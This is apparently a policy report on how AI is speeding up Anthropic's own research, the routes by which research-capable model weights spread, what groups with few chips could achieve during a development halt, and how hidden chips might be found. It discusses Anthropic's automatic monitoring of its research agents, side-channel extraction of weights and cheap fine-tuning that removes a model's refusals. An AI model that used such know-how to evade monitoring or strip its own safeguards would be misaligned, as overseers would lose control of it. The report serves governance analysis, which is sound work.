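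Until November 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. Its August risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model, again reported no sustained doubling of speed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later card, for the smaller Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times.

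On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the first detailed outside assessment. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The higher figure comes from counting new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

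METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, an 80 per cent share means that AI alone raised it to roughly 1.8 times its earlier level.

The headline figure is less certain than it looks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually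 slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers can't examine it.

Even so, the assessment largely supersedes the earlier denials of a doubling, which were less clear-cut than they sounded. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report had a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low,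 but thought these models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. But individuals can gain a lot while the company gains only modestly. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole. If a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If half the work goes 12 times as fast, for example, the whole goes about 1.85 times as fast. The half is only an illustration, since nobody outside Anthropic knows the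 real fraction. The company does report that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

Before METR's report, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers' productivity gains were probably too small to cause a large acceleration. That now looks too cautious in Anthropic's case, but an outsider with a copy of the same model might not gain as much. In August, Anthropic was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time on a single internal platform, and it also had expert staff and large clusters for experiments. How much of the speed-up would remain without those resources depends partly on what an actor with few chips can achieve.

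### Hosted access

Customers of a hosted model can get help with AI research without having the weights. They send in a problem and receive code, plans for experiments or an analysis of results. This is the easiest way to use a leading model, and the only route of spread that the developer can later close.

In Anthropic's own research, an automatic monitor checks every agent's actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags some 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. This suggests that a company that hosts a model can supervise agents at a very large scale. But Anthropic was supervising its own agents and knew what its staff were using them for. A customer may lie about his purpose, and much AI research looks like ordinary programming.

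When the host closes an account, the customer keeps the code he has received and whatever he has learned, including any better training method the hosted model helped him build.

### Open release

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and the developer does not learn who has it. The release is irreversible because copying costs almost nothing and a copy is as good as the original. If a thousand people download a model and the authorities destroy 999 of the copies, the last holder can supply a thousand more the next day. To undo the release, the authorities would have to find every copy, including those on disconnected drives, and know that they had found them all. By contrast, seizing half of all smuggled chips halves the computing power they provide.

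Barnett considers an intermediate case in which a developer gives the weights only to selected partners. Authorities might then be able to step in before the weights spread further. But checking that no partner had made another copy would be extremely difficult, so the approach depends on partners the authorities can trust.

A released model may also become more useful with age, as people train it further or build better tools around it. Ordinarily a newer model soon makes it obsolete, so its continued availability causes little concern. But if a halt stopped frontier development, a model released shortly beforehand would stay close to the frontier for as long as the halt lasted, and a hidden group could use it as a starting point.

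### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a model file doesn't get the owner's tools, training data or staff, and gets later versions only by stealing them too.

Theft can also give someone a model before its public release. The Indian Express describes three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026, as the systems behind the recent acceleration. The public could not download them or buy access, but a thief could have moved directly from an open model to the best system inside a leading company. Policies based on how far open models trail the frontier would not have covered this case.

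A stolen model usually reaches fewer people than a publicly released one, at least at first, because someone who stole it for an advantage has good reason not to share it. The authorities then have fewer people to find, but they may not know to start looking, since the thief won't announce the theft and the owner may not notice it for months, or at all. Even if police recover the thief's computers, they can't be sure that he had no other copy.

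### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, without getting a copy of that model's weights. The developer needs a base model and chips to train it, but can avoid some of the work of figuring out how to produce good answers. The result is a new set of weights, which the developer can keep, publish or improve.

It is uncertain how much research ability distillation transfers. Skills with checkable results, such as making training code faster, are probably easier to copy than judgement about which experiment to run, because whoever trains the copy can tell which answers were right. A distilled model might therefore come close to the original on coding benchmarks and still be much worse at research. No published measurement establishes the size of that difference.

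A developer that never publishes its model's weights may still see some of the model's abilities reappear in someone else's open model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The developer can withdraw access to the model it hosts, but it can't withdraw the open one. Closing the accounts used to collect answers prevents further collection but doesn't remove the answers already collected or the model trained on them. Distillation is also hard to prove, since two models can resemble each other for innocent reasons. Developers publish some of their methods, and anyone may have trained on the AI-written text that is now common on the web.

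### Independent reinvention

A laboratory can also develop the same abilities independently. It then has the weights and knows how to make them, so it can build the next model without the first developer's help. The first developer has no grounds to sue it and no access to cut off. Of the five routes, this one needs the most chips and skill, though algorithmic progress keeps lowering the requirement. Barnett points out that both frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on efficient distributed training.

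Finding out what works is a large part of AI research, so a few hints from a leading developer may save others many failed experiments. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave this as one reason for the redactions in METR's report. He wrote that disclosing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He has a commercial interest in secrecy, but the argument is plausible because METR found that training compute does not explain the acceleration. If better methods explain it, someone could describe them to a rival in conversation.

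For the public to oversee automated research, outsiders need detailed evidence to check how fast the frontier is moving, but publishing that evidence may help others catch up. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check.

### Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how these routes can combine. It is one of the strongest open-weight models. In a comparison that Xiaomi, a Chinese competitor, cited in September, K3 scored 44 on the general intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Two other open-weight models were slightly ahead, GLM-5.3 with 45 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 46.3. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, led the index later that month with 58.

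A government that objected to K3 would therefore also have to worry about its close substitutes. The licence terms would help little. A licence can stop a large company from using a model in a product, because the company has a reputation and assets to lose, but it is unlikely to deter a covert project that is already breaking a far more serious rule.

Models of this class do not run on an ordinary home computer. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a one-terabyte model takes at least thirteen of them, which means two standard eight-chip servers. Many universities and medium-sized companies have that much hardware, but hobbyists do not.

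Moonshot also faces a disputed American accusation that it used distillation to make K3. Whether the accusation is true matters more for K3's successors than for K3, because K3's weights are already public and proof of misconduct would not undo their release. If it is true, a leading open model owes part of its ability to access that closed developers sold, and stricter control of that access could delay the next one. If Moonshot instead reached this level through its own research, such control would achieve less than its supporters expect. Moonshot may also have combined the two, using distillation for some skills and its own training for others.

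### Why a developer cannot prove deletion

Suppose a company agrees to destroy a research-capable model that it has trained but not released. Inspectors from a rival state could watch the company wipe its drives, but they would not know whether an employee had made another copy the week before.

Barnett considers whether a company could solve this by keeping tamper-proof logs of every movement of the weights throughout training. Someone might still extract the weights through a side channel, meaning physical traces of a computation, such as variations in a chip's power use, that reveal something about the data inside. The developer, which is the suspect here, would find extraction much easier than the outsiders most security work guards against, because it owns the building and can handle the chips.

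States would also have reason to suspect each other, because one that secretly kept a copy while the others deleted theirs would have a head start if the agreement collapsed. Even a state that had deleted every copy would therefore get little trust from its rivals.

Barnett concludes that if a developer creates such a model, its inference should at least be monitored and surveillance for leaks should continue. Even that may fail, because the weights may have leaked before the surveillance began. Deleting the model doesn't restore the situation that existed before training, but it does remove the copies that a careless employee might leak or an ordinary thief might find.

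### From benchmark lag to research lag

The time governments have to prepare for the spread of capable open-weight models depends on how far those models trail closed ones, and estimates of that lag are a year or less. Epoch AI put it at about four months in 2026. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, but warned against generalising from that result. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on one high-end gaming card matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. That estimate is now more than a year old, and the gap may have widened or narrowed since.

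Mythos Preview reached its 52-fold speed-up on training code in April 2026, so with a lag of four months, an open model should have matched it around August. By the same estimate, open models would match those that Anthropic was using in October by around February 2027. Both dates assume that research ability spreads as fast as benchmark scores, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

One is that a benchmark may measure the two kinds of model differently, because developers can tune a model to do well on known tests. METR's estimate of acceleration fell when it included other companies' models, and METR said one possible reason was that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks. If open-weight developers tune more heavily, their models are further behind in real research than their scores imply. The cyber result is somewhat better evidence because it concerns practical tasks,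 but breaking into a computer system gives quick and clear feedback, which testing a new training method often does not.

The comparison also usually involves public models, while frontier companies do their research with newer ones. One Anthropic model finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased when METR reported in November. The best open model may therefore be several months further behind the best laboratory model than behind the best public one. If the frontier now moves twice as fast as it did, a four-month lag represents as much progress as an eight-month lag did before.

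However, a hidden project only needs a model good enough to speed up its own work, and that level doesn't rise as the frontier advances. Once open models pass it, hidden projects can use them even if the gap to the frontier widens. Much of the useful work, such as writing and debugging experiments, resembles tasks on which open models are already close to the frontier. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, and that AI could speed it up considerably even if models never acquired good research judgement.

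Direct tests of open-weight models on AI research tasks could settle part of this, but few exist. Anthropic's training-code results, for example, cover only Claude models. An outside group could give K3 and its rivals a similar task with the same starting code, time and compute, then have specialists judge longer projects as Kirgis and colleagues did. Until someone does, the four-month lag is best read as a warning about how soon open models might become research-capable. It could be wrong by many months in either direction. A government that waited to act until a clearly research-capable model was released could no longer recall the weights.

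## How far an actor with few chips could get

By Barnett's figures, two ordinary servers can run a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. But a group has to do research to improve on the model it downloaded, and the model's developer used its large cluster to test new ideas as well as to train the model.

### How many agents the chips could run

The number of research agents that a stock of chips can run depends on the size of the model and on how fast the chips produce text. The sizes of open models are public. The rest of this example rests on round assumptions:

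- The weights take up one terabyte, like those of the top open models.
- One copy runs on sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. That leaves 280 gigabytes for the text the agents are working on.
- Each agent needs about five gigabytes of this memory, so one copy serves about 50 agents at once.
- The sixteen chips together produce 2,500 tokens a second, or 50 for each agent. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.
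- Every chip runs agents all the time, and none runs experiments.

This comes to about three agents per chip. Ten H100s don't have enough memory for the uncompressed model, so their owner would have to compress the weights to about half their size and lose some accuracy. The last column of the table shows how much training the same chips could do in a year instead, at 40 per cent of their top speed.

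| H100-equivalents | Agents at once | Training operations in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 30 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 | about 3,100 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | about 310,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

The agent numbers could easily be several times higher or lower, because a skilled operator gets more text out of each chip and an agent that has to keep a long program in its context needs more memory. Even so, 1,000 chips would run about a tenth as many agents as the 30,000 on Anthropic's internal platform, though with a weaker model.

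### Why more agents may not mean faster progress

To find out whether a new training method works, an agent has to train one model with the change and one without, compare them, and repeat the comparison at larger sizes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was used for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models it released. A group that uses all its chips to run agents has none left to test the agents' ideas.

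A simple model shows how much this might slow a small group down. Let the pace of research be proportional to compute raised to a power *e*:

pace = *k* × *C*ᵉ

Here *C* is the compute available for research, and *k* is everything else, such as the quality of the AI model and the skill of the staff. If *e* is 1, a laboratory with half the compute works at half the pace. If *e* is 0.5, it can work at half the pace with a quarter of the compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a value of 0.5, rather than estimating it, in a study of two rival countries.

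Suppose a leading laboratory has a million H100-equivalents and everyone else has the same AI model and know-how. The table gives each actor's pace as a percentage of the leader's.

| H100-equivalents | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 32% | 56% |

A group with 1,000 chips, a thousandth of the leader's compute, would need 1,000 years to match one year of the leader's progress if *e* = 1, 32 years if *e* = 0.5, and less than six if *e* = 0.25. Much of the dispute about small actors is about the value of this exponent, which nobody has measured well.

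There are good reasons to expect research progress to grow less than proportionally with the number of chips. Agents that work side by side often try the same things, so doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in its model of automated research. A laboratory also runs its most promising experiments first, so its millionth chip adds less than its thousandth. Both effects narrow the gap between large and small actors, because the extra work that only a large actor can do is mostly repeated or less promising.

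The formula overstates what a small actor could achieve in one way, because it sets no minimum size for a useful experiment, and some methods may show a benefit only on clusters that the actor doesn't have. But it also assumes that every actor has to discover everything alone, which understates the progress of a small group that can read what others publish and copy what leaks.

### When agents can replace experiments

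As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more and better agents. Whether this speeds up research depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. Labour substitutes for compute if a careful agent can design one experiment that settles what a careless agent would need ten to find out. But if agents can learn whether a method works in a large model only by training one, labour and compute are complements, and additional agents have to wait for chips.

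Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the yearly improvement in algorithms with an equation:

improvement in *A* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms, *K* is research compute, and *L* is research labour, human or artificial. The function *F* combines compute and labour into research effort, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* determines whether earlier discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and *λ* accounts for the loss from overlapping work. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily labour can replace compute within *F*. Labour and compute are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

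If AI does all the research, a group with a thousandth of the leader's chips can run only a thousandth as many agents and experiments, so it can't make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other. In this equation, the simple model's exponent *e* then equals *λ*, so the group's handicap depends on how much of the leader's larger effort is wasted on duplicate work. Substitution between agents and experiments matters later, once better algorithms let the same chips run more agents.

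Whitfill and Wu ask when algorithms would improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips, once AI can replace human researchers. If *σ* is above 1, *φ* + *λ* has to exceed 1, which they consider possible. If *σ* is below 1, *φ* alone has to exceed 1, which they find implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

The estimates of *σ*, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, are based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Counting raw compute gives a *σ* of 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily. Counting how many experiments of near-frontier size the compute could support gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from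 zero, which would mean that adding labour without running more large experiments achieves nothing.

The data don't show which of the two versions is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that the second result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. The OpenAI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies a very different ratio, with nine times as much compute used for experiments as for final training.

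In the second version, a small actor's progress depends most on how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. A group with 1,000 chips can do a good deal of useful work if tests at a thousandth of frontier size reliably predict results at full size, but hardly any if only tests at a tenth of full size are reliable.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that agents can replace more compute than economists would expect from other industries. It starts from a standard formula that gives compute and labour equal weight. If the two are complements, even unlimited numbers of brilliant agents on fixed hardware could make research at most 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) times as fast as today, where *σ* measures how easily one can be substituted for the other. With a *σ* of about 0.7, an estimate for American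 manufacturing, this ceiling is five or six times today's pace. At 0.83 it is 32 times, and at 0.91 about 1,000 times.

The ceiling on research pace falls in proportion to the number of chips. With a thousandth of the leader's compute, a group with unlimited agents could reach about half a per cent of the leader's present pace if *σ* is 0.7, about 3 per cent if it is 0.83, and the leader's full present pace if it is 0.91. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, so the small group's position could be anywhere from hopeless to very strong.

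Some of Forethought's reasons for this range apply to actors of any size. The economic estimates come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a staff who were all as good as the best employee would make progress six times as fast as a staff of average employees.

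Forethought also argues that a group can run more experiments without more chips, because more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. It adds that the world has been able to run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the view that only experiments of that size count. But laboratories were adding chips rapidly throughout that decade, so they could run many more mid-sized experiments, which a hidden group with a fixed number of chips could not.

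Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an explosion despite bottlenecks, meaning that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The forecast is for a leading developer, but a group with a thousandth of the leader's chips could make up for its hardware with a thousandfold gain, and a 100,000-fold gain would give it a further hundredfold. But the group would probably take much longer to get there, and its methods would have to work as well in small training runs as in large ones.

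### What small experiments have achieved

Useful discoveries in AI have often needed little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the analysis that Scher cites, Barnett (2025) used the original research on 36 methods found in two large models to estimate how many operations each method's experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. About half the methods needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would also have ruled out only about half of them.

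One of the methods is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips of the time. One H100 at full speed could repeat all their experiments in about eleven hours.

A quarter of the methods took almost no computation to develop. Many of these carry out the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can confirm that the result is unchanged without training a whole model. This work suits AI agents because a computer can check it immediately. Some of it still requires many chips working together. Developing one way to spread a model's training over many machines took the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

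The number of operations used to develop a new method also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that took almost none. If these trends continue, developing the median method in 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett points out that researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to limit their use, so they may have used more than they needed. But his figures omit failed experiments and much of the later testing at large scale. They also cover only methods for the initial training of open models, not those that closed companies keep secret.

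A method that took little compute to discover may still help someone with a large cluster much more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations. Even after allowing generously for innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

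The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at different sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. At the training budgets of 2023, the extrapolated gain from switching to the transformer is 352-fold. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data also became more valuable with scale. Together these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

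Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones. A small laboratory also has trouble recognising these algorithms, because one that helps only at scale looks unremarkable in a small test. The transformer took few resources to invent, but developers who could train large models got most of the benefit.

However, the "small scale" in this study means much less computing power than any hidden project would have. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that progress over a decade may have been only about 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, but a single H100 performs that many in ten seconds. Their 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10²² operations, which ten H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed would complete in just over five weeks. Even a group with ten chips could therefore get most of the gains that supposedly belong to large developers.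 Methods that pay off only at the scale of current frontier runs would be a real obstacle for such a group. The study doesn't show how common these methods are, because it covers innovations only up to 2023 and its own models had at most 29 million parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme formula for how the benefit of better algorithms depends on compute: capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² until the developer gets more chips. A group with a thousandth of the leader's training compute would have a ceiling a millionth as high on this scale.

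The same researchers doubt that the past is a reliable guide here. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they had more and more compute and so looked for them. AI agents confined to a few chips would have strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. It is unknown whether many such methods exist.

Small groups could also pool their discoveries. A hundred groups with ten chips each could test many ideas that need little compute and publish the results. But until now large developers have identified the few that work in large models, and nobody could legally do that during a halt. The groups would therefore have many promising methods but little idea which of them to combine.

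### Whether improvement would feed on itself

A slow start would matter less if each improvement made the next one come faster. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this could happen at a leading developer once AI can do all the research. They estimate that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months, while the research effort needed to sustain that pace has grown more slowly, so doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency. With full automation, doubling efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, whose work would then more than double efficiency again.

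Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles. Fixed hardware can run only a limited number of experiments, and each new model takes months to train. They think more efficient methods could ease both. Their argument depends on completely automating AI research, which no laboratory has done.

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more immediate question: is today's partial automation already enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips? In their model it is enough if the product of three factors exceeds 1:

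return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, which rises by about 6.5 points with a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The middle factor, the gain in research productivity from each additional point, therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

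They have almost no direct evidence on that factor. As a rough check, they take a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with AI, and spread this gain over the 16 points by which the company's models had improved since February 2025. The result is a gain of 9 per cent per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower still. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, and they don't rule out that the gain per point will soon reach the threshold.

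A second calculation in the same paper links the middle factor to the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. On the paper's somewhat dated figures, a developer would have to spend at least half its research budget on agents to reach the threshold, leaving at most half for experiments and staff.

In a METR experiment on diminishing returns, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found easy improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. Almost any group can afford a few thousand dollars, so a small actor can collect the easy improvements almost as well as a rich one. But it can't expect to get much further by running more copies of the same agent.

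The think tank IFP raises the possibility that even fully automating AI research would only keep progress at its current rate. That could happen if new ideas became harder to find about as fast as agents became better at finding them. A small group would then progress at the slow pace its compute allows, with no acceleration to make up for having few chips.

The threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model doesn't depend directly on the number of chips. If a leading developer crossed it, a small group with the same AI model might cross it too and accelerate from a much lower starting speed, provided it could still learn something useful from the experiments it could run. An explosion at a large laboratory would therefore be a reason to worry about small ones, though not proof that they could repeat it.

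### Adapting, catching up and passing

How much a chip shortage limits a group depends on whether it wants to adapt the model it has, catch up with the most advanced models or surpass them.

Nearly anyone who can run a model can easily adapt it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If an open model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token and a group trains it on 100 million tokens of examples, the training takes 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or less than three hours on sixteen H100s at a fifth of their top speed. A run of that size could stop a model from refusing certain requests or adapt it to a particular kind of programming. A group with ten chips could do something similar with a compressed model. To make the model noticeably better at research, the group would have to let it attempt many tasks and reinforce what worked. That takes much more compute, so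 it is more practical for a group with 1,000 chips.

Catching up means matching the best model anyone has. While frontier models keep improving, the cheapest approach for a small group is to wait for the next open release, though this still leaves it months behind. If a halt stopped both frontier development and new releases, the group would have to close the remaining gap itself.

Suppose the gap equals six months of the leader's former progress, and the group has a fixed stock of chips and gets no help. On the simple model, 1,000 chips would close the gap in just under three years if *e* is 0.25, 16 years if it is 0.5, and 500 years if it is 1. With 100,000 chips, the times are 11 months, 19 months and five years. With ten chips, it would take about nine years even if *e* is 0.25, and 158 years if it is 0.5.

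The group may also have to train a large model from scratch. Barnett's comparison with the frontier models of 2025 implies that training them took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. Performing 10²⁵ operations would occupy 1,000 H100s for more than nine months, leaving no computing power for experiments or agents. Ten H100s would need about eighty years. Better methods would reduce both times, and a group that improved an open model step by step could avoid some of this training.

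Passing the frontier is harder than reaching it, because the group can no longer copy a proven method. It has to find new methods and confirm them at a size nobody has tried, or train a larger model than anyone else has. A group with ten chips could contribute a useful idea, but it could pass the frontier alone only if it found a way to make capable models with far less compute. With 1,000 chips, success would require a low exponent and small experiments that predict large results well. An actor with 100,000 chips has as many as some developers used to train frontier models, so it could plausibly pass a halted frontier within a few years. Such an actor no longer has few chips, though, and would most likely be a state or a large company.

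The length of the halt therefore matters as much as the size of the group. On the middle assumption of *e* = 0.5, a two-year halt would be quite safe from a group with 1,000 chips that started six months behind. But Barnett and Scher think a halt may need to last decades, which would give the same group time to catch up and then keep advancing.

### If the leaders have the same tools

The developer of a research-capable model can do whatever a small group can do with it, but with more chips, more specialists and a newer version. In an open race, the developer would normally stay ahead and might well extend its lead. This is a strong reason to doubt that a hidden group will suddenly become the most powerful actor in the world.

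A leader's advantage only partly answers the worry about enforcement. If a certain level of capability lets an actor do great harm, that actor is still dangerous when someone else has a better model. The leader might use its advantage to find and fix weaknesses before others could exploit them. That would help a great deal in computer security, where a fix can reach millions of machines within days, but much less against threats nobody knows how to defend against.

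During a halt, the leader has the same tools but is not allowed to use them to move ahead. Gan calculates how long its advantage would last against a rival country that starts six months behind and keeps going. In this example, both countries' stocks of chips double every six months, and the follower catches up after 12 months, or after 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

Gan's follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, the spread of methods that the leader has already worked out, and the rest from its own research. That research goes at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace, which corresponds to roughly 2 per cent of the leader's compute at *e* = 0.5. As the follower closes the gap, it has less to learn from the leader, so its progress from diffusion falls towards zero. Without diffusion, and with a fixed stock of chips, the same equations give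 a catch-up time of a little over three years.

These inputs are illustrative. Several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from diffusion. If Gan is roughly right about that share, a halt slows the followers as well as the leaders, because the leaders stop producing methods to copy. A follower that also can't add to its chips could rely only on its own research.

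## Finding hidden chips, projects and agents

How far a hidden group gets depends heavily on how many chips it can keep. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how large a cluster has to be before authorities can expect to find it. Koopmanschap and Barten split enforcing a limit on AI hardware into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to stay workable even if small clusters become dangerous, because inspectors can follow known chips one by one. They think the third will fail first, because smaller clusters are harder to find.

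### Counting chips

Production records are the best place to start, because very few companies can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced ones, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If officials know how many chips left the factories, they can subtract the ones they have located to find how many are missing. In principle this can reveal even a single missing chip, but not where it went.

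Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since one actor would have to hold every missing chip to reach it.

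Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, built from public sources, covers sites with only 15 per cent of the chips. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Both figures could be right, because Epoch counts only what it has located and confirmed from outside. But even if Kokotajlo is right, the remaining one per cent of today's stock is about 200,000 chips.

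Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Barnett notes that they may leave no formal records for financial investigators or supply-chain inspectors to find. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. With a range that wide, nobody can say with much confidence where any particular 10,000 chips are.

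Prosecutions give firmer numbers for a few cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips over about eight months. At $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips. Investigators can evidently uncover an operation of this size, but the case doesn't show how many similar ones they missed.

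A data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, and buying them leaves traces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes using customs data to follow the key components of large computing facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private documents could expose a hidden data centre. These methods should work best for sites with thousands of chips, because an order for a few servers looks like any ordinary company's order.

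### Cooling, heat and electricity

Large clusters are easier to find than data or algorithms because they take up space and use a lot of power, as UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. In satellite images the most useful sign is the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how that sign fades as a facility gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of finding it from space |
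|---|---|---|---|
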